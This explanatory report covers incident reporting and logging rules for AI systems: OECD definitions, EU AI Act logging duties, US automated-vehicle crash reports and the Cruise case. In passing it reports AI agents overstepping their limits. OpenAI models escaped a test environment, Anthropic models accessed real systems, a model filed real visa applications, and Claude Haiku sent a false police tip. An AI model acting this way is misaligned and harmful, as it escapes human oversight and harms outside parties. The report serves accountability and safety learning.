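# Incident reporting and logging rules for high-risk and frontier AI systems

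## What incident reports and logs are for

An AI incident report is a notice that an AI system has caused harm or nearly did. The firm that developed or used the system usually files it with a public authority. Such reports draw on logs, which are records of events that the system makes automatically while it runs. Airlines, hospitals and nuclear plants have used incident reports for decades, and governments have begun to ask for them from companies that develop or use risky AI systems. These rules were tested in July 2026, when models belonging to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, escaped from a test environment into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

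Governments want incident reports so that engineers elsewhere can learn what failed and prevent a repeat, and so that whoever caused the harm is held responsible, perhaps with a fine. Wei and Heim (2025) call these aims safety learning and accountability in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which compares reporting in nine US industries, from aviation to pesticides. One system rarely serves both aims, because an engineer who expects a fine has a good reason not to report.

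### From a log to a changed rule

Suppose a retail chain buys a program that scores job applications and rejects everyone below a cut-off. In EU terms, the vendor is the provider because it developed the program and put it on the market, and the retail chain is the deployer because it uses the program in its own work. On 3 March the vendor ships a faulty update that makes the program read any school-leaving year before 1985 as blank and score the application at zero. As a result, the program rejects nearly every applicant over 60 within seconds.

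People can reconstruct this later only if the program stored the right data. A useful log records the time of each application, the software version, the fields the program read, the score and the outcome. An analyst can then sort the rejections by school-leaving year and see that the zero scores began on 3 March. Without the log, the only evidence is the rejection emails that applicants received, and nobody can count the people the program rejected.

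Someone also has to notice the fault. The retail chain might compare hiring rates by age every quarter, or a rejected applicant might complain. People tend to complain to the firm they dealt with directly. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. Job applicants would likewise write to the retail chain, which cannot see the code, and the vendor would hear of the fault only if the chain passed the complaints on. If it doesn't, the authorities may learn of the fault from a newspaper. In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, urged the UK government to find out about new kinds of AI harm through incident reporting rather than the news.

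On 11 May an analyst at the retail chain spots the pattern, and someone must decide whether to classify it as a software bug, a run of complaints, or an event that the firm is legally required to report (a "serious incident" in the EU AI Act, a "critical safety incident" in US state laws on the most capable models). Firms benefit from choosing the mildest label, and loose definitions let them do so. Wei and Heim give an example from US data-breach law. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data from notification, and companies then stayed silent even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this gap, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

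If the firm classifies the failure as a bug and files no report, the vendor can quietly repair the program for that customer alone. Other vendors whose programs use the same component to read dates will still have the fault, and the authority cannot notice that three of them have had the same failure within a year.

A report alone gives the authority a description of the incident and perhaps the number of people affected. Investigators need the log again to find the cause. Without an investigation, an official might guess that the program had learned a bias against older people from past hiring decisions, order the vendor to retrain it, and leave the date fault in place. Nobody can write a sensible requirement until the cause is clear. One such requirement would be that vendors run every update on a fixed set of applications from all age groups before they ship it. Without a requirement like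 this, the next update can bring the failure back. Wei and Heim found no agreed methods for investigating AI incidents or for evaluating the remedies.

A duty to report can lead firms to log less, because those that fear litigation may deliberately keep fewer records, as Wei and Heim warn. This is a reason to require logging separately rather than rely on a reporting duty to produce it.

### Incident, near miss and hazard

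The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies, has drafted definitions for governments to share. The dividing line is whether harm has happened. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads directly or indirectly to harm of at least one of four kinds:

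- injury or damage to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

A hazard, in the same scheme, is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident.

The rejections after 3 March are an incident because they violate the rights of older workers. If an engineer had seen the zeros after the update went live and withdrawn the update before any rejections went out, that would have been a near miss, which Perset and Aranda class as a hazard. Faulty code in a version that the vendor has not yet released is also a hazard.

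They also grade incidents by severity. A serious incident involves a death, serious damage to health or comparably grave harm of the other kinds. A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or a society and may exceed its capacity to cope. Small incidents can add up to a serious one, so four thousand lost interviews may amount to a serious violation of rights even though each is a minor harm. Perset and Aranda leave that judgement to each jurisdiction.

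Wei and Heim define an incident as any event that did harm or could have done, so the midnight near miss is an incident. They use "hazard" only for the underlying flaw in the system. A law that required reports of "incidents" would therefore cover the midnight episode under their definition but not under the OECD's. The narrower definition would leave out a great deal of information, because near misses far outnumber harms. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of the reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harmful events. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, argues that a collection of near misses can expose controls that fail repeatedly, which a single accident cannot do.

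*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) turns the OECD definitions into a form. It takes 88 candidate items from four existing databases and frameworks, keeps 29 and makes seven mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's link to the event, details of the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm. For the hiring tool, the form would list the type of harm as "human or fundamental rights", the business function as human resource management, the affected group as workers, and the system's autonomy as the highest grade, with no human in the loop. The names of the system and its developer are optional, which makes sense for a form that anyone may fill in, including a rejected applicant who doesn't know who wrote the software. The same minimum would be too low for the vendor's own report, but the framework lets governments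 make more items mandatory. The OECD's statistics depend on the press. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts news stories into 14 themes, so the hiring fault would be counted only if a journalist found it.

### Agents, sandboxes and transcripts

The hiring tool performs one narrow task. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out many steps towards a goal with little or no human direction. Developers test agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the model away from other systems. The log of an agent's run, called a transcript, contains the agent's actions and, where the developer keeps it, its written reasoning.

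Sandboxes can fail through ordinary human error. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and a testing partner left a test environment connected to the internet. Models then gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic was able to discover this afterwards because it had the transcripts. It began reviewing them on 23 July 2026 and found incidents dating back to April.

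An agent can break out of its limits without hurting anyone, so definitions based on harm fit such events badly. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, therefore starts from the agent's conduct ("super intelligence" is the agencies' term for advanced AI). It introduces the term "control incident" for an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach the limits its operator set on the task or the measures that secure human oversight. The event need not affect outsiders. If an attacker directed the agent, for example with instructions hidden in a web page, the agencies do not treat the result as primarily a control incident.

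Hoefer describes an event that seems to fit. An Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications over the summer. The department processed none of them. Under the OECD's definitions, this looks like a hazard at most. The hiring tool, by contrast, harmed many people without stepping outside its task.

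### Four dates

Arguments about whether a firm reported an incident late are often about when the deadline started running. The incident happens, someone detects it, the firm understands what went wrong, and the firm tells someone, all on different dates. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) gives most of these dates for a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent an invented witness tip to a police website in Philadelphia.

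| | Hiring tool (invented) | False police tip (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 3 March | 18 July |
| Detection | 11 May | 28 September |
| Understanding | 29 May, when the vendor traces the zeros to the date field | no public date |
| Notification | 5 June, to the authority | 7 October, to the police; 9 October, to the public |

The police complained of a two-month delay "in detecting and reporting" the tip, which combines the time Anthropic took to notice the event with the time it then took to report it. Anthropic noticed the event after 72 days and called the police nine days later. It would therefore have met a legal deadline of ten days from detection, but missed a deadline of ten days from the event by more than two months.

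A reporting deadline that runs from detection is fair to a firm that could not have known about an incident sooner. It also favours firms that seldom check for incidents, unless the law separately requires logs and monitoring. A deadline that runs from understanding would be looser still, because the firm itself decides when it has understood. "Awareness", a common term in reporting rules, can mean either detection or understanding. Wei and Heim address this problem for severe incidents by suggesting a short notice soon after discovery, which the firm may amend as it investigates. An authority could not calculate reporting delays from the OECD form alone, because the form's only date field is for the first known occurrence, and that field is optional.

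### Whom the rules cover

Some laws cover AI systems based on their use. EU law classes a system as high-risk, and attaches special duties to it, if it is used for purposes such as hiring, credit scoring or biometric identification. A hiring tool qualifies however small or simple it is. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a notice on draft guidance, lists the aims of incident reports for high-risk systems as early detection of risks, accountability, quick action and public trust. The Commission announced there that the reporting duty would start in August 2026, but EU legislators have since postponed it.

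Other laws cover models according to how capable they are, whatever people use them for. Capability is hard to measure in advance, so legislators use the amount of computation in training as a stand-in. US state laws define a frontier model as a general model trained with more than 10^26 operations. EU law presumes that a general model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs to its category for the most capable ones, "general-purpose models with systemic risk".

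An operation here is a single addition or multiplication. Training consists of running text through a model and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, after each batch. A common estimate of the total is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training program works out the correction. A model with 10^12 parameters and 10^13 tokens of text comes to 6 × 10^25 operations, above the EU's line and below the American one. Twice as much text would take it past both. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need some 3,200 years to reach 10^26, and 20,000 such chips would need about two months.

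Developers can calculate before training starts whether a model will cross a compute threshold, so the rules can cover internal models, which a developer tests or uses but has not released. But compute is only a rough measure of danger. The hiring tool would fall far below any such threshold, and the false police tip came from one of Anthropic's smaller models. NIST, NSA and CISA set no number and address organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision. This description is closer to the actual concern but harder to apply in a law, since a firm could dispute whether its agents are "highly capable".

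### Mandatory and voluntary, confidential and public

Mandatory systems usually require firms to report only severe harm. They can also change behaviour. Wei and Heim cite a study in which a duty to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut identity-theft complaints by 10.1% on average. Voluntary systems are better suited to collecting reports of near misses. A widely cited model is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports from aviation staff since 1975. NASA runs the system because it does not regulate airlines. It removes the reporters' identities, and the aviation regulator may not, with some exceptions, use the reports to punish anyone.

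US railways copied the scheme, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim suspect that few AI developers would join one either, since they compete hard and already hold back information about their models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes a voluntary agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities, though it is unclear how much they use it.

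Confidentiality involves two separate choices: who learns the reporter's name and who reads the contents. In a confidential system, the body that receives a report knows who filed it but withholds the name, while in an anonymous system even that body doesn't know. The contents may stay with the authority, go to other firms without identifying details, or be published, as Anthropic's account of the police tip was. Publication lets outsiders check a company's story and learn from it, but it also gives material to anyone who wants to sue. Hoefer points out that the most useful report, which sets out what failed and what the engineers knew at the time, is also the most useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. Similarly, in a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians were more likely to report an incident if a court could not demand the report.

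## Crash reports for automated vehicles in the United States

Since 2021, carmakers and robotaxi companies in the United States have had to report crashes of vehicles that drive themselves or help a driver to steer. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, requires these reports under its Standing General Order 2021-01 and publishes most of what it receives. Years of data are therefore available under the order, but not yet under newer AI reporting laws.

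The order covers two kinds of technology. Level 2 driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, steers and controls speed, but a human driver must constantly watch the road. An automated driving system (ADS, Levels 3 to 5), such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, does all the driving in at least some conditions.

### Who reports, and by when

Only companies that NHTSA names in the order have to report. They are carmakers, suppliers of driving hardware or software, and operators of automated fleets. NHTSA served the first order on 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021), and the list had 106 names in May 2026. An existing statute lets NHTSA demand reports from anyone, so it needed no new legislation.

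A crash counts if it happened on a publicly accessible road and the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Without that window, a company could leave out a crash in which the system handed control back to the driver two seconds before impact. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in effect since 16 June 2025, sets the deadline by the worst outcome of the crash:

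| Worst outcome | Level 2 | ADS |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | 5 days | 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away | no report | 5 days |
| Property damage above $1,000 | no report | 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, but the ADS vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | no report | 15th of the next month |

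The five days start when the company receives "notice", which means information from any source, including a news story or a customer's complaint, whether or not the company has verified it. Because an allegation is enough, this removes the ambiguity of "awareness". If a company later receives materially new information about a serious crash, it must file an update by the middle of the following month, but it has no duty to look for such information. The penalty for a late, incomplete or untruthful report is up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

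The first version was stricter. Companies had one day to report a serious crash and, according to the trade magazine Fleet Maintenance, had to file an update within ten days. The first amendment, in August 2021, moved filing to an online portal without changing much else. The second took effect in May 2023 and gave companies five days to report less serious crashes, according to *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023). The third abolished the one-day deadline, removed the towing of a Level 2 car as a reason to report a crash, and excused companies from reporting most minor crashes in which another vehicle hit theirs. It also ended the monthly reports that companies had to file even when they had no crashes.

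NHTSA estimates the yearly paperwork at 19,208 hours across all companies, down from 31,319. In a May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the agency kept the order unchanged and announced plans to make it a permanent regulation. It declined to require reports of near misses, citing the extra burden.

### How many crashes

Raw totals overstate the number of crashes. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, combined all the ADS files up to August 2026 and found 3,773 filings. Keeping only the latest version of each report left 3,336. Removing crashes in parking lots and cases where nobody had verified that the system was engaged left 3,031, and merging reports of the same crash left 2,668, or 29% fewer than the raw total. A reading of the narratives then removed another 218 that described no collision, or a crash that happened on private property or with the system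 off.

The number of reported crashes has grown quickly along with the robotaxi fleets. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026), an analysis by NHTSA staff, counted 65 crashes of light ADS vehicles in the second half of 2021, 495 in all of 2024 and 434 in the first half of 2025. Rear-end collisions were the most common type, and in 97% of them the other vehicle ran into the automated one.

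Tesla accounts for most of the Level 2 reports. Electrek, a news site on electric cars, counted 3,763 Tesla crashes by July 2026, about 85% of the industry's total, according to 凤凰网's Chinese summary, *一个月撞207起创纪录！特斯拉自动驾驶事故超2021年全年* (2026). *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports that July 2026 then became Tesla's worst month so far, with 236 crashes, four of them fatal.

### Why the counts are not a safety ranking

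The 85% figure does not show that Teslas are more dangerous than other cars with driver assistance. Companies do not have to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles drive, so crash rates cannot be calculated from the reports. The reports are well suited to monitoring incidents but not to comparing the safety of systems, a distinction that *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) draws.

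Waymo publishes some mileage, so its case shows how much the missing figure matters. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insurance pricing, counted 648 Waymo crashes in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026 and estimated the miles from the company's announcements. Dividing one by the other gives these rates:

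| City | Crashes | Estimated miles (millions) | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 7.0 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.2 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.9 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.2 |

Austin has the fewest crashes but the highest crash rate. The true rate is probably lower, because the paper divided the miles among cities according to each city's share of all Waymo driving up to December 2025. Waymo started late in Austin, so the city probably had a larger share of recent driving than of the total.

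Comparing these crashes with those of human drivers takes still more work, because companies must report scrapes that few people would mention to the police. For *Rise of the machines*, a study by the US insurers' road safety institute, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) had staff read the crash narratives and judge whether a reasonable person would have called the police. The staff answered yes or maybe for 22% of the crashes. Using mileage from Waymo, the researchers found that the company's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. They warn that coding narratives by hand will become unsustainable as fleets grow.

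NHTSA regards the order as an early-warning mechanism and has refused to use it to collect mileage, which it can request when it investigates. The carmakers' association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, complains that the data lack this context, but also that the order is a heavy burden, which collecting mileage would increase.

Companies also differ in how many of their crashes they learn of. Some cars transmit data to the maker almost immediately after a collision. Other makers hear of a crash only if the owner complains, and the owner may not mention that driver assistance was on. NHTSA warns on the web page that accompanies the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, that a company may report more crashes simply because it has better telemetry. A maker that collects little data can therefore look safer, and the order does not require it to collect more.

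The form also lets companies report the same situation differently. When a car has nobody at the wheel, Waymo enters "None" as the type of driver, whereas Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors has since closed, entered a remote operator. Jang found that a search for "None" in the years 2021 to 2024 returned 455 Waymo crashes and one from all other companies combined. Tow-aways are also a poor measure of severity. Only the automated vehicle was towed in 791 crashes, compared with 159 in which the other party's was, largely because fleet operators collect any car that cannot resume driving itself.

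Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. Electrek found that Tesla had redacted 99.9% of its narratives, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redacted almost nothing. Tesla has argued that publication would harm it financially. NHTSA can still read the full text, so the redactions mainly stop researchers and the public from checking what happened. Hill and Parkinson (2026) raised the same concern in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, after three more deadly crashes came to light in November.

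The public files can also understate deaths, because each report gives only the severity of the worst injury. A crash that killed three people looks the same as one that killed one. In July 2026 this affected the reports of a Tesla crash in Maryland that killed three people and one in Minnesota that killed two, according to 凤凰网's *4起致命事故、至少7人丧生！特斯拉辅助驾驶单月236起事故创纪录* (2026), another summary of Electrek's reporting.

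### From reports to an investigation

The reports are more useful for spotting a repeated failure. On 21 September 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into comma.ai, a small company that sells a driver-assistance device that owners install in their cars. Five cars using its openpilot software had run into stopped or slow vehicles, killing three people and injuring eleven. According to *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026), NHTSA learned of the crashes from reports under the order, a consumer complaint and enquiries to the police. The agency's first review suggests that openpilot may not have detected the vehicles ahead or responded to them properly. The investigation covers about 30,000 devices.

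Five crashes among 30,000 devices would barely affect a statistical comparison, but they were similar enough to justify a closer look. The public would have had trouble finding the pattern. Lambert found only four of the five reports in the published files.

### The Cruise crash

An agency can miss a failure if the company leaves it out of the report. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard, ran into her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over to the kerb, dragging the woman underneath it for about 20 feet at roughly 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

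Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning. The company's statements to journalists described the first collision and the braking but not the dragging, which Cruise also left out of its one-day report and ten-day update to NHTSA. On 3 October, employees played a recording of the crash to officials from several agencies by video call, but did not mention the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that Cruise later hired to examine its conduct, concluded that staff had meant the officials to learn of it from the video, and that a poor internet connection had probably prevented some of them from seeing the whole recording.

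California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it saw a recording that ended when the car first stopped. Cruise disputed this. The department heard about the dragging from another government agency, asked Cruise for the full video and received it on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended the company's permits for driverless cars. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November to change how the software responds after a collision.

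The fines came later and totaled about $2.1 million. California's utilities commission, which licenses robotaxi services, imposed $112,500. NHTSA settled for $1.5 million in September 2024 over the incomplete reports. That November, Cruise agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000 and admitted that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. Losing the permits cost the company far more, since it could no longer run its service in its home city, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

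Cruise's report could be misleading because of what it omitted, even if everything it said about the first collision was accurate. The video exposed the omission because an agency had learned from another source that there was more to see. NHTSA nevertheless rejected calls in 2026 for independent verification of reports, arguing that verification would delay them and that the agency can investigate for itself.

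### What vehicle recorders capture

The event data recorder is investigators' most common source of crash data, and video is not always available. It is a small memory, usually in the airbag controller, that saves readings from the moments around an impact. US rules do not require carmakers to fit a recorder, though nearly all do. The rules do specify what a recorder must store, including speed, throttle, braking, seat belt use and airbag deployment. Pre-crash readings have traditionally covered five seconds at two readings a second. In December 2024 NHTSA adopted a rule that raises this to 20 seconds at ten readings a second for future vehicles. The EU requires event data recorders in all new cars.

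None of the readings on the US list shows whether software was driving. The recorder may also miss a collision with a pedestrian, because it has to save data only when an airbag deploys or the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds. Suppose a car of 1,700 kg hits a person of 70 kg at 30 km/h, about the speed of the Cruise taxi. By conservation of momentum the car slows by

30 × 70 / (1,700 + 70) ≈ 1.2 km/h

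Emergency braking reduces the speed by about another 5 km/h in that time, and the total is still below the trigger. A California law goes further by requiring automated vehicles to store sensor data from at least 30 seconds before any collision, but the dragging happened after the collision.

UN Regulation 157 requires cars with automated lane-keeping systems, which can drive on motorways and similar roads, to record whether the system or the driver was driving. The United States does not apply the regulation. In countries that do, each of these cars must have a "data storage system for automated driving", which records when the lane-keeping system switches on or off and why, when it asks the driver to take over, when the driver overrides it, and when it begins an emergency manoeuvre or a controlled stop. The storage system also records detected collisions and serious faults. Each entry has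 a date and a time accurate to the second, and the memory must hold at least 2,500 entries, roughly six months of use, before it overwrites the oldest.

This log contains no images and no continuous record of speed, so investigators also need an event data recorder. In the Cruise taxi, such a log would have shown a detected collision and, seconds later, a manoeuvre to pull over. An official reading it would have known to ask why the car had moved again, but only the cameras could show that a woman was underneath.

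## Logging and minimum safety requirements for high-risk systems in the EU

The UN regulation on automated lane-keeping lists the events that a car must record. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires logging for a much wider range of technology, from hiring software to face recognition, but mostly lets developers decide what to record. The Act's logging rules start to apply on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

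### The duties to record and to keep

Article 12 of the Act is a design rule for providers. A high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The text, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* reproduces with the new dates, requires the system to record events that are relevant for:

- identifying situations in which the system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or may have changed so much that the provider must assess it again
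- the provider's monitoring of the system after sale
- the deployer's monitoring of the system in use

One log can serve all of these purposes. The aai-institute engineering guide *Record-Keeping* recommends an inference log, which records details of each model run. Engineers can search it for inputs that caused unwanted behaviour and check for drift, a gradual change in the data that makes a model less reliable. For the invented hiring tool, such a log would have exposed the faulty update of 3 March.

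However, Article 12 does not list what a hiring tool must record. A vendor could log only errors and restarts and argue that this is enough for a simple tool. The faulty update produced no error message, so such a log would not have shown it.

Article 19 also requires providers to keep the system's logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Banks and other financial institutions keep them with the documents that financial law already requires. The maximum fine for breaking these duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small firms.

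Six months of records would have been enough for the hiring tool, because an analyst spotted the fault after ten weeks. But if the first complaint had come in October, the retail chain might already have deleted the records from March. The Act has no explicit rule that stops deletion when someone complains.

### Who holds the logs, and how authorities get them

Providers and deployers have to keep only the logs that are "under their control", a phrase the Act does not define. If the retail chain runs the hiring tool on its own servers, it controls the logs. If the vendor runs the tool in the cloud, the vendor probably controls most of them, and the chain may have access to little more than a dashboard. The records can also be split, with the scores on the vendor's servers and the recruiters' decisions on the chain's. Article 13 requires the vendor's instructions to explain, where relevant,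 how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs.

Many products also involve another company. The hiring tool, for example, might send each application to a general-purpose model run by a different company, which would then hold the record of what the model received and returned. Article 25 requires the vendor and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply. The contract determines whether this includes logs, and for how long. The Act covers anyone who puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so a vendor cannot avoid it by moving its servers abroad.

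Article 21 requires providers to give a national authority access to the logs they control, but only if the authority makes a reasoned request. Article 26 requires deployers to cooperate with authorities. The authority is usually the market surveillance authority, which enforces product rules. The European Commission's AI Office takes this role, with some exceptions, if the same company or group developed both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on.

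The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires equality bodies and others that protect fundamental rights to send requests under the Act to the market surveillance authority. The authority must answer without undue delay, and these bodies keep any power they have under other laws to ask a company directly. An equality body investigating the hiring tool would need to act quickly because the logs may be deleted within months. After a serious incident, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* requires the provider to tell the authorities before altering the system in ways that could obscure the cause, but the article does not mention logs.

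### The record of one face search

Remote biometric identification means recognising people, usually at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. This is the only use for which Article 12 lists minimum contents. Suppose that police in February 2028 search video from a railway station for a robbery suspect and get a match. The system must record at least the following:

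| Required content | Entry in the log |
|---|---|
| Start and end of each use | 14 February 2028, 09:12:04 to 09:13:31 |
| Database searched | Regional wanted-persons database |
| Input that led to a match | Still image from platform camera 7 |
| People who verified the result | Officers 2207 and 3154 |

The log includes the names of two officers because Article 14(5) bars the police from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing and border control, and the field for the officers' names may then be left empty.

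Suppose the police arrest a man who turns out to have been abroad during the robbery. An investigator can establish when the search ran and which database it used, judge whether the image was too blurred to identify anyone, and question the two officers. The required fields omit the similarity score, so she cannot tell whether the match was strong or barely above the threshold. They also omit the other candidates, the software version, the state of the database that day, and who ordered the search and why. Without the version and the old database, she may not be able to repeat the search.

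The system has to keep the image only if the search finds a match. An officer with a poor image could sharpen it, change the lighting and search again until the system finds someone. The log might then show nine short uses with no image and a tenth with one. An investigator would find this suspicious but could not see what the officer had tried. If the officer ran all ten searches in one session, the log might show only a single start and end time, because a draft European logging standard, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, defines operational use as a continuous period in which the system is active and identifying people.

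The required log fields don't include the number of faces checked, so the false-match rate can't be calculated from them. The American crash reports have the same problem because they lack mileage. A system that produces 11 false matches in a day has a false-match rate of 3.7% if it checked 300 innocent people and 0.02% if it checked 50,000.

Other rules fill some of these gaps. Article 26(10) requires the police to document each search of recorded material in the relevant police file. The EU directive on data protection in policing requires logs that show when and why someone consulted personal data and, as far as possible, who that person was. The investigator could therefore probably find out who ordered the search and why, but from records other than the AI system's own log.

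### What the Act leaves open

For all other high-risk systems, the Act requires "a level of traceability" that suits the system's purpose, and leaves the detail to technical standards. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), the draft international standard ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the technical basis, and the CEN draft, prEN 18229-1, adapts it to the Act. Companies do not have to follow either. But once the Commission publishes a reference to a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system which follows the standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers.

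The CEN draft would make the duty more precise by requiring logs that let an authority or the provider verify that the system was running as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. A hiring system's log without version numbers would not meet this requirement. The draft also requires logs to be kept longer where harm is irreversible, until someone can identify the harm and trace its origin, which may take more than six months.

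ISO/IEC 24970 is looser, at least in the version that went out for comment in November 2025. In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. According to CEN's *Artificial intelligence*, which contains much of that version, an organisation "shall" identify its needs for integrity and confidentiality, but log entries about events only "should" carry a timestamp, and logging "can" include a check that nobody has tampered with the log. However, the provider must explain in the technical documentation how it chose the events to log, how accurate any timestamps are and what the system does when the log's memory is full, so an auditor could at least find out why something is missing.

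Article 12 does not mention tampering. Article 15 requires protection against outsiders who try to manipulate the system, but not against a firm that alters its own logs to hide a failure. A common safeguard is a hash chain, in which each log entry includes a hash of the previous one. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from data, and any change to the data changes it, so an edited entry no longer matches the hash in the next entry. A firm that controls the whole log could still recalculate every hash undetected, unless it regularly deposits the latest one with an outside party. US federal guidance addresses tamper-resistant logs directly, and altered transcripts became an issue in the OpenAI escape of July 2026.

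The logging rules are also unclear for AI agents. Suppose the retail chain replaces its scoring program with an agent that searches for candidates online, writes to them and hands a shortlist to a second agent. The system is still high-risk because it is used for hiring, but Article 12 does not specify whether the log must include each web search, message and handover, or the agent's written reasoning. Under the ISO/IEC draft, a log can include records from interacting AI systems but does not have to. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that even a log of inputs, outputs and tool calls falls short of Article 12 where people and AI work together, because many failures arise from unclear roles, poor delegation and weak oversight. No authority has yet had to decide whether the law requires more than such a log.

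The high-risk rules also do not cover most agents that are being tested. The Act largely exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, and a general-purpose model is not high-risk merely because it is capable. Article 12 would therefore not have required a transcript of the false police tip in Philadelphia.

Both standards are still drafts. ISO/IEC 24970 reached its final-draft stage in spring 2026, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still lists it as a final draft. CEN released its own draft for comment in May 2026 and expects to publish the standard on 30 May 2027, followed two weeks later by the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970.

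### Data protection and storage costs

Investigators want detailed logs that go back a long way, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and to delete it when they no longer need it.

Articles 19 and 26(6) of the AI Act apply unless data protection law provides otherwise, while the GDPR's right to erasure does not apply where EU law obliges a company to keep the data. Suppose a rejected applicant asks the retail chain to erase her data after two months. The GDPR sets no shorter period for AI logs, so the chain can probably refuse until the six-month minimum ends. After that, it must be able to justify keeping the logs, for example because discrimination often takes longer to emerge. The maximum fine for breaking the GDPR's basic principles is 4% of turnover, compared with 3% for failing to keep logs, so a cautious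 lawyer may well advise deleting them as soon as the six months end.

Removing identities helps in some cases. The hiring log could use codes instead of names and still show that the zeros went to people who left school before 1985. In the face search, the image is the evidence, so blurring it would make the log useless. The police would therefore have to keep the image of a wrongly matched man's face for at least six months, partly to protect him.

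Checking for ethnic bias is harder still, because it requires data on ethnicity, which the GDPR specially protects. The Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. The Digital Omnibus extends this permission to deployers, so the retail chain could compare rejection rates across ethnic groups itself where strictly necessary.

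VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association, notes that the ISO/IEC draft limits long-term storage to logs that the law requires. The draft allows third parties access only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage and later deletion.

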